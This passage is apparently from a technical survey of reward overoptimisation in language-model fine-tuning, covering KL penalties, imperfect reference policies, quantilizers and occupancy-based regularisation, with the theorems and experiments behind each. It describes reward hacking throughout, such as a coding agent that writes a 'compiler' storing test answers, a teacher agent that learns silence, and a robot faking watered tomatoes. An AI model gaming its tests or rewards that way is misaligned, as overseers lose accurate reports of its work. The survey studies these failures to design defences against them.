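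In a second experiment, a policy was trained to attack an 8B reward model by feeding it raw tokens without the prompt. The upper tail of the reward distribution became heavier than a normal distribution's, and under a KL penalty the second reward model's score again rose and then fell. So a trained policy can find extreme scores in a real reward model, at least when it has an unusually direct way to search for them.

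Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean can rise by at most the total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(KL/2). This limit is 0.02 at a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats. But at 2 nats it reaches 1, the full range of the reward, so it excludes nothing, and Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 and 10 nats. Bounding the reward can also introduce an error, because a trading agent trained on clipped profits can receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

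A policy can still exploit a bounded reward in ordinary ways. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to explain the decisions of access-control rules by citing the relevant features. The rules were small enough to compute exactly which features mattered. One proxy rewarded any set of features that was enough to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant features did not lower the reward. The proxy reward reached 0.940, while the exact score on held-out rules fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.871.

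Even when the reward is unbounded, training may never find the policies that the theorem proves exist, because on-policy training can reinforce only responses that it samples. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed KL penalty, reward and KL will more likely both grow, perhaps along with true utility. They are less optimistic about a fixed limit on KL. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Once it reaches the limit, it can still gain reward by exploiting larger errors, and the easiest way to offset the extra KL is to let the quality of its normal responses fall back toward the reference level.

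Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of utility. This weakens the optimistic fourth theorem and leaves the first three intact, since they don't assume independence. A simple example shows what can go wrong. Let utility be normal with standard deviation 1, and let the error be normal with standard deviation 2 for responses of middling utility, between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from middling responses with lucky errors, so selecting ever higher scores cannot push average utility beyond 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1, the top of the middling range.)

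### True reward rises and then falls

The main evidence that KL matters in practice came earlier, from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

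In both cases, gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d = √KL and the starting reward set to zero, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: R = d · (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Gold reward peaked higher when the proxy reward model was larger or trained on more labels.

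Two of their findings count against relying on a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. When they added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

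Heavy tails are only one possible explanation for the fall. Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed noise could not have caused it, because gold reward would then keep rising with the proxy. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the goal, and that responses with large errors may tend to be bad ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows goal and error to be correlated. When both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting higher scores still raises the goal, whatever the correlation. When the paper pairs an exponential goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where the goal is small, selection drives the goal to its minimum. Jointly normal variables cannot produce a rise followed by a fall, because the expected goal is then a straight-line function of the score. To produce that pattern,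 the dependence has to change as scores get higher. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from the reweighting formula, which is that errors among the highest-scoring responses cause most of the damage because exponential weighting magnifies them.

How far a policy can safely move also depends on how good the proxy is. In the model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would justify about 6 more nats. They tested a related prediction with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters, using best-of-n and direct reweighting of sampled responses. The highest gold reward achievable with each proxy grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Methods with no separate reward model can also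 overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them too.

### Pass/fail rewards and agents

Under a pass/fail reward, the optimal policy keeps the relative frequencies of all accepted responses, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong cannot change. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether this holds in actual training. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each. At the start, about 13% of the probability on accepted answers was on wrong ones. When every problem had a different wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, although the median run was at 11%. At a higher learning rate,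 training with the same wrong answer for every problem raised the share in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

Shared weights caused this pattern, which disappeared when every problem had its own copy of the model. With shared weights, accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. A checker's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much cheating will result from training. Errors that reward the same shortcut across many tasks are more dangerous than the same number of unrelated errors.

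In agent training, the proxy often covers a shorter period than the real goal. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated food wholesaler in which empty shelves and missed deliveries reduce later business. When they trained an open model on a proxy for single restocking decisions, the daily proxy score rose but the value of the business over 90 days fell.

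Coding agents can overoptimise without further training. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests of the same features in combination. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored the answers to the test inputs. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. Some of the gap probably comes from difficulty making features work together, since weaker models had larger gaps. But the models' weights never changed, so their KL from the reference policy was zero. A limit on fine-tuning therefore does not constrain an agent that writes many programs and keeps whichever scores best.

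True reward can rise while a dangerous kind of failure becomes more common. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that a robot trained against a learned visual reward completed its task more often but also acted on the wrong object more often. Gao and colleagues' method would have recorded this as an improvement, because it measures average quality, not the frequency of each kind of failure.

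## The case that the reference policy is only an imitation of what is trusted

A bounded reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it wouldn't help if the reference policy gives too much probability to things that the people it learned from would never do. In RLHF, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often a model fine-tuned on example answers. People trust whoever wrote those answers, but the KL penalty measures the policy's distance from a model that predicts the answers.

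Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a reward-seeking policy can take advantage of the gap between trusted demonstrators and a model that imitates them. They assume only that the demonstrators avoid certain bad outcomes. Their concern is training that pursues reward by exploiting the imitator's uncertainty, not imitation alone. In fact, Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity's survival.

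Some reference policies are even further from anything a person demonstrated. *ARMOR* (2026) used the best model so far as its reference, and reports that anchoring to the original base model quickly made performance worse. Trust in such a reference has to come from testing, which covers only the situations somebody thought to try.

### KL has no triangle inequality

Training the reference policy π₀ to predict demonstrations from a trusted policy τ makes KL(τ ‖ π₀) small, and the fine-tuning penalty keeps KL(π ‖ π₀) small for the fine-tuned policy π. Safety depends on KL(π ‖ τ), which can be infinite even when the other two are as small as you like.

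To prove this, for any ε between 0 and 1, let τ never take some harmful action, and let π₀ and π both take it with probability ε/2. Then KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0 and KL(τ ‖ π₀) = −ln(1 − ε/2) < ε, but KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite because π sometimes takes the harmful action and τ never does.

With ε = 0.01, the imitation scores an excellent 0.005 nats on the measure used to train it, yet it takes the forbidden action once in 200 attempts. Prediction training averages over what the demonstrators did, so it only slightly penalizes an imitation that occasionally does things they would never do. One failure in 200 may be tolerable, but fine-tuning can make such failures much more frequent.

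### Why the switch has a one-time cost

Suppose a reference policy predicts what a teacher would do in an unfamiliar kind of class. It assigns 99.9% probability to an ordinary teacher, who stays silent on 1% of turns, and 0.1% to a teacher who has stopped talking for good. If a fine-tuned policy never speaks, its first silent turn adds 4.51 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, the second adds 2.30, the third 0.09 and the fourth 0.001. The total never exceeds ln 1000 = 6.91 nats, because each silent turn is evidence for the second hypothesis and so makes further silence more likely under the reference policy. Without that hypothesis, every silent turn would add 4.6 nats, and twenty would add 92.

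Cohen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently open-minded imitator always leaves an opening like this for reward-seeking behaviour. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable rule for continuing a sequence. It represents each rule as a program and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves the weight. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the weights as data comes in.

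The description length of a thing, written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces or recognises it. A million zeros have a short description, such as "print 0 a million times", but a record of a million coin tosses almost never does.

Now take any utility function U between 0 and 1, such as the total reward of a run after rescaling, and any event E that has just happened for the first time. Let v be any target below the best achievable expected utility, and let p be the imitator's probability for the history so far. Theorem 1 states that some policy π scores above v with

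KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · p) + d

The constant d covers the code that joins the pieces together. The KL covers the whole remaining run, under whatever observations make it largest. (The printed theorem divides by log 2, and the tighter form here follows from its proof.) The proof has five steps:

1. For each program in the imitator's collection, write a modified copy that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues U. The additions take at most Δ bits.
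2. The copy's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. E had never happened before, so the original and the copy have made identical predictions. No amount of past data can favour one over the other.
4. The originals' weights sum to 1, so the copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total.
5. After E, every copy predicts the same reward-seeking policy π. The imitator thus gives each sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it, and the log-ratio cannot exceed Δ · ln 2.

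If Δ is 30 bits, the switch costs at most 20.8 nats, whether the policy then acts ten times or ten million times. The demonstrators' good conduct appears nowhere in the bound. They may have behaved perfectly for years, but nobody has seen what they do after E. (A cap on total variation distance would be worse, according to the same paper, even with a perfect reference policy.)

More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unseen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest unseen event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof allows the agent to wait arbitrarily long, perhaps until step 10^(10^10), so it exaggerates the problem for a system with a limited life. But a much shorter wait is enough, because the step count reaches a new power of two before the history doubles in length, and "step 2³⁰" takes hardly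 more bits to describe than "step 2²⁰". Until then, the policy can copy the reference without using any of its KL budget. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The term K(v · p) can be small even though p, the probability of a long history, is a tiny number with many digits. Any v below the optimum is allowed, so v can be chosen to make v · p a round number with a short description. If p is around 2^(−1,000,000), its order of magnitude takes about 20 bits to describe, plus a small overhead, and seven more bits bring v within 1% of the optimum.

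Step 1 is more doubtful. "Maximise reward" is a short instruction, but carrying it out requires a vast search over policies, and Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight however long they take to run. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot reserve probability for a brilliant plan it cannot compute, though it can for silence or repetition. The theorem is therefore most relevant to current models when a very simple behaviour scores well.

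### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested this with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model not yet trained to follow instructions. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

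They first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a KL budget into the network. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use, then mixed its own distribution with the base model's in the proportion that would use that amount.

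The budgets were 10 and 20 nats for a whole episode, which is tight compared with the targets Ziegler and colleagues set for much shorter texts. Cohen and colleagues ran three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and shorter turns left room for more replies. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. As in the example of the silent teacher above, most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. The 10-nat budget was too small to guarantee silence, but the agents used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

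GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the one from the less optimised policy:

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and 10-nat agent | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference and 20-nat agent | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

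The effect persisted in longer episodes. When Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same KL budgets, the average KL per token fell by half. Empty turns stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because a longer episode leaves more time after the switch.

It is less clear whether the imitation gap caused all this. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a budget of 10 nats is enough to switch completely to something the reference does in one episode out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep answering with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from the reference model. This is plausible, but they had no human baseline. A budget of 20 nats is enough to switch completely to anything with a probability of two in a billion, so the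 agent might have been able to stay silent within that budget even if the reference had modeled real teachers perfectly.

A cleaner test needs a demonstrator whose true probabilities are known. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses such a demonstrator, though to study a different question. It trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games played by an exactly Bayesian player. After a failure, the models switched to another action about as often as that player would. Reinforcement learning then replaced this hedging with firm decisions, which were usually better because the reward was correct. This supports the idea that fine-tuning amplifies options to which the imitator still assigns some probability.

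Like other on-policy training, though, this training could reinforce only actions that the model already tried. A behaviour with a probability of 2⁻³⁰ would almost never appear in a training sample, so a budget of 21 nats permits much more than ordinary training is likely to find. Silence was probably easy to find because even one empty turn could increase the reward.

Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test one link in their argument. In the theorem, the agent's behaviour is simple because "maximise reward" is a short instruction. In the experiment, silence was simple in itself and happened to score well. Mixtral is also a weak model by 2026 standards, and the worst outcome was rudeness from the teacher. A stronger reference would presumably imitate teachers better in ordinary conversations. But the theorem concerns unprecedented situations, where a good record on past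 data is much less reassuring, and the experiment did not include any.

### A reference that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose building the reference policy from the lowest plausible probabilities instead of the average ones. The method comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator ranks its candidate models of the demonstrator by posterior weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any kept model gives. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the demonstrator acts instead.

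Suppose three kept models give probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0 to deleting a file. The imitator deletes the file with probability 0, leaves it alone with probability 0.8, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

The guarantee is short enough to prove here. Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator model. With probability at least 1 − α/w, that model always stays among those kept. The pessimistic imitator, ν, then never gives any action a higher probability than τ does, so ln(π/ν) ≥ ln(π/τ), and averaging under π gives

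KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ τ)

Any policy within a given KL budget of ν is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrators' own policy. If the demonstrators would never do something, ν gives it zero probability, and so does every policy at a finite KL from ν. Cohen and colleagues summarise the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The rule fixes the reference policy but still limits only the KL from it, so a harmful mistake that the demonstrators occasionally make can still become much more frequent within the budget.

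The fine-tuned policy must also be allowed not to act. In the file example, the probabilities add up to 0.8, so a policy that always acted would have a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats at that step alone.

Requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated an assistant that learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients, using about half a million candidate models. Across 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Their theorem limits the expected sum of the cubes of the request probabilities, but for this example the limit is about 10⁵⁰ if all candidates start with equal weight. The theorem therefore shows that requests eventually dwindle, but gives no useful estimate of when.

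Two assumptions are harder to satisfy outside a simulation. The candidates must include the demonstrator's exact policy, and someone has to set α well below a prior weight that nobody knows. The full method is also intractable. A set of separately trained networks might replace the kept models. But Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the set covers every plausible model of the demonstrator.

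A different objection is that the method limits what the AI can achieve. In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter said the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another thought that people can judge results well beyond what they would do themselves, and might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues partly concede the objection, as they expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best that an unconstrained system could reach.

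### Attempts to make caution practical

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes the most similar method that can be run in practice. The method takes several models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. It draws a response from a randomly chosen model and compares the probabilities that all the models give that response. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them. If two models give a response probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0001 and s is 1, the method accepts it about 1% of the time. After R rejections, it abstains. The risk of an unsafe response is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, for any definition of unsafe.

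In practice, even harmless language models can give very different probabilities to the same text, and the procedure then mostly abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that tosses a coin after the last rejection to decide whether to abstain or release one of the best-supported rejected responses. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models have learned from much the same text. If they all give a little probability to the same simple behaviour in a new situation, taking the lowest of their probabilities does not protect against it. Kalai and colleagues filter finished responses and do not use the result as a reference policy for further training.

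Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL penalty and use the same kind of open-mindedness that the imitator has to make an agent safer. Their agent models its environment by Solomonoff induction and allows for rewards as low as −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After an unprecedented event E, some of its models predict rewards of −L from then on, for the same reason that some of the imitator's models in Theorem 1 predict reward-seeking. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for a fixed constant C, these predictions lower the expected reward enough that a trusted mentor takes over. The agent therefore never causes E before a mentor has.

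That protection raises the guaranteed limit on how many times the agent hands over for safety, which grows in proportion to L. With L = 2³⁰ and a planning horizon of about 100 steps, the limit exceeds 100 billion. The agent also avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and it might build a successor that lacks its restrictions. Like the pessimistic imitator, it cannot be run as specified. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) avoids Solomonoff induction by assuming that what an agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. It proves that an agent can then learn to perform well while asking a mentor for help on a share of steps that approaches zero.

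*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Bayesian predictor to estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause a specified harm. Surrounding software blocks the action if that estimate is too high. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, and the data separates facts from people's claims so that the predictor does not simply imitate people. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. It sets out requirements for such a system but does not build one. Its guarantee also excludes mistakes caused by too little data, and the reward-seeking policy in Theorem 1 exploits a lack of data about new situations.

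## Keeping the anchor but changing the distance

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy while still using KL divergence as the distance. Other researchers would keep a vetted reference policy but change the distance, because the average KL divergence between actions can hide large increases in rare outcomes. The average also doesn't account for where actions lead, so a slight change repeated many times can take a system into situations that the reference policy almost never reaches.

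### Sampling from the best of the reference policy's behaviour

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to keep rare outcomes rare. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the problem using the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks everything the reference policy might do by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities. For q = 0.1, an approximate version could draw 1,000 responses from the reference policy, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and return one of them at random.

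The kept outcomes have a total probability of q under the reference policy, so making them sum to 1 means dividing each by q:

π(y) = π₀(y) / q if y is in the best fraction, and 0 otherwise

(If an outcome straddles the boundary, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) No outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so a quantilizer obeys a ratio cap of 1/q. Now let c(y) ≥ 0 be any harm that the proxy reward leaves out. Its expected value satisfies

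E_π[c] = Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q) · c(y) = E_π₀[c] / q

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the reference policy's, and the bound holds without anyone specifying the harm in advance. If the reference policy deletes a database once in 10,000 runs, the quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000.

According to the LessWrong post *When to use quantilization*, this is the best worst-case guarantee available in Taylor's setting. If a policy makes some outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy, that outcome might be the harmful one, and the guarantee fails. Every policy with the guarantee must therefore obey the ratio cap. A quantilizer gets the most proxy reward possible under the cap by raising the probability of the top-scoring outcome to its limit, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

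The cap also holds in the cases where KL does badly. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², a quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps only the rewards above 10, so its average reward cannot exceed 20. If an imitator assigns a probability of 2⁻³⁰ to reward-seeking behaviour, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 follows that behaviour in fewer than one in 100 million runs, whereas a KL budget of the same size, ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, would allow it in about 13% of runs.

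The cap on the probability ratio also limits performance. When rewards are normally distributed, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the reference policy's mean, the top 1% average 2.67, and the top 0.1% average 3.37. Moving from each of these levels to the next weakens the guarantee tenfold and gains less than one standard deviation. Sampling from the top 10% uses 2.3 nats of KL divergence. A policy with the same KL limit but no cap could gain 2.15 standard deviations instead of 1.75, so the cap reduces performance fairly little on routine tasks. The reduction is much larger when good answers are rare. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in 100,000. Solving it half the time would take a cap of 500,000, which would also allow a one-in-a-million disaster to happen half the time.

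Some familiar methods are closely related to quantilizers. Under a pass/fail reward, the reference policy conditioned on success is a quantilizer whose q is the success rate. Best-of-n sampling makes a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, because each of the n draws produces that response with the reference policy's probability. For normally distributed rewards, best-of-10 raises the expected reward by 1.54 standard deviations, a little less than the quantilizer with the same cap on the probability ratio.

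All of this depends on the reference policy rarely causing the harm. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the reference is a human teacher. Teachers may leave some possible failures out of a reward function, but they should remember to include the mistakes they often make themselves. If the reference policy makes a harmful mistake in 5% of runs and the reward function ignores it, a cap of 10 allows the fine-tuned policy to make that mistake in up to 50% of runs.

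Replacing KL with a different distance can also make things worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises reward under a limit on total variation distance raises the probability only of reward-optimal actions. If it raised the probability of any other action, moving a little of that probability to an optimal action would increase the expected reward without increasing the distance, so the policy would not be maximising reward. The theorem holds even when the reference policy is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. With a limit of 0.04, a policy can put 4% of its probability on the highest-scoring plan even if careful people would never carry it out. A finite KL divergence, a finite chi-squared divergence and a ratio cap all rule that out. The total variation limit does prevent the probability of any failure from rising by more than 4 percentage points, but a limit small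 enough to guard against catastrophic failures would leave almost no room for improvement.

### Comparing where policies go

A quantilizer for an agent has to account for whole runs, because two steps that each obey a ratio cap of 10 can together make an outcome 100 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to choosing a policy for an environment with finitely many states, where the unknown harm is a penalty term in the reward. It shows that the resulting policy needs no memory of earlier states, and it gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The expected harm over a run depends on how often the policy reaches each state and what it does there.

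The occupancy measure records exactly this. For a situation s and an action a,

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ over t of γᵗ · 1(s_t = s and a_t = a) ]

where 1(…) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. If every step had a probability 1 − γ of being the last, μ_π(s, a) would be the probability that the run ends in situation s with action a. (As γ approaches 1, μ_π usually approaches the long-run share of time given by the stationary distribution.) A policy's normalised expected reward, J(π, R), is the average of R under μ_π.

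Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this measure to explain why reasonable proxies fail. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The paper therefore defines a proxy R̃ as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward R across the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. Optimising the proxy then moves the policy into situations where the correlation no longer holds.

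Their Theorem 5.1 limits the damage. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. For any policy that only does things the reference policy sometimes does,

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_π₀) ) }

In words, true reward improves if the gain in proxy reward exceeds a penalty for the change in occupancy. To prove this, let Z and Z̃ be the two rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Then Z̃ − rZ has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy measure shifts the mean of Z̃ − rZ by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², and rearranging gives the theorem.

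This suggests maximising the proxy reward minus σ̃√(1 − r²) · √χ². The reference policy scores zero on this quantity, so any policy that scores above zero has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. But the guaranteed improvement is modest, at most 0.27 standard deviations when r = 0.5 and χ² = 1. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments in which a better policy exists but no policy scores above zero. The theorem concerns average true reward, so a policy that usually does slightly better but very rarely causes a disaster could satisfy it, unless the true reward penalises the disaster heavily enough.

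### What action distances miss

Theorem A.5 in the same paper covers penalties on actions that use any f-divergence, such as KL or chi-squared, averaged over the steps of a run and scaled by any increasing function. For each such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy beats the reference policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true reward.

A numerical version of their construction, with γ = 0.99, shows how. An agent spends three quarters of its discounted time in two states that it cannot influence, where the proxy and true reward agree (+1 in one, −1 in the other). Under the reference policy, the remaining quarter divides equally between a working state and a broken state that nobody can repair. The true reward is +1 in the working state and −1 in the broken state, and the proxy reverses these values. The overall correlation between the proxy and true reward is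 0.5.

In the working state, the reference policy takes the action that breaks the system with probability 0.01 at each step. Fine-tuning raises this to 0.02. The KL divergence in that state is 0.0039 nats, or 0.0003 when averaged over all steps. But the system now spends 16.7% of its time in the broken state, up from 12.5%, so the proxy reward rises by 0.083 and the true reward falls by the same amount. A penalty on the average KL divergence would need a coefficient above 250 to outweigh the gain in proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions over states is 0.0276, which gives a penalty of √(0.75 × 0.0276) = 0.144. This is larger than the gain of 0.083, so the change lowers the occupancy objective.

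With γ = 0.999 and breaking probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the average KL is ten times smaller, but the harm is about the same. So no fixed penalty on the average KL can work in every environment, although a developer who knew the environment could still choose a large enough coefficient.

The theorem depends on averaging over steps. If we instead sum the agent's divergence over the run, with the same discounting, it is about 0.03 nats in both versions of the example. By the chain rule, this sum is at least as large as the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. A small KL budget for a whole episode therefore limits changes in occupancy, but a small KL per step may not. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for a chatbot the discounted sum and the occupancy KL are equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The two can differ for agents, whose environments are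 often random and can reach the same state by several routes.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen Theorem 5.1 by finding the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. If E is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, the true reward changes by at least

r · E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²)

also in standard deviations. In the example above, this gives −0.083, exactly the loss that occurred. Theorem 5.1 gives −0.122.

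### The five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these ideas in five settings where optimising a plausible proxy is known to go wrong. In a traffic simulator, a policy controls a few cars among human drivers. The true objective is commuting time, but the proxy is average speed. Without an anchor, a controlled car learns to stop on the on-ramp, which blocks the cars behind it and lets the highway flow freely. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out political costs. In a small grid world, a robot that waters tomatoes can make them all look watered by standing in a sprinkler. The language-model task uses a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward.

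The remaining environment simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy chooses insulin doses, the true reward measures the patient's health risk, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. The reference policy imitates a standard insulin controller.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

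| Environment | No anchor | Reference policy | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

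In the glucose task, a policy whose actions stayed close to the reference policy's tended to give only slightly less insulin at each step. But blood glucose depends on the whole history of doses, so the small shortfalls accumulated until the patient's typical level was far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy applies directly to those glucose levels, because the reference policy rarely lets the patient reach them.

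Most of the improvement in this task came from comparing occupancy instead of actions. KL on occupancy scored −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared on occupancy, while chi-squared on actions scored −74.8. The choice of divergence mattered more in the tomato world, where KL on occupancy scored 6.86 and chi-squared scored 9.17. In the pandemic task, KL on the distribution of states alone scored best, at −10.24.

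For the language model, regularizing actions is equivalent to regularizing occupancy, so the last row compares only the divergences. Median rewards differ little, but chi-squared was more reliable. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' responses with the reference model's, each of the five chi-squared models won 52% to 54% of the time. The KL models' win rates ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of the five runs exploited the proxy even at the best KL weight.

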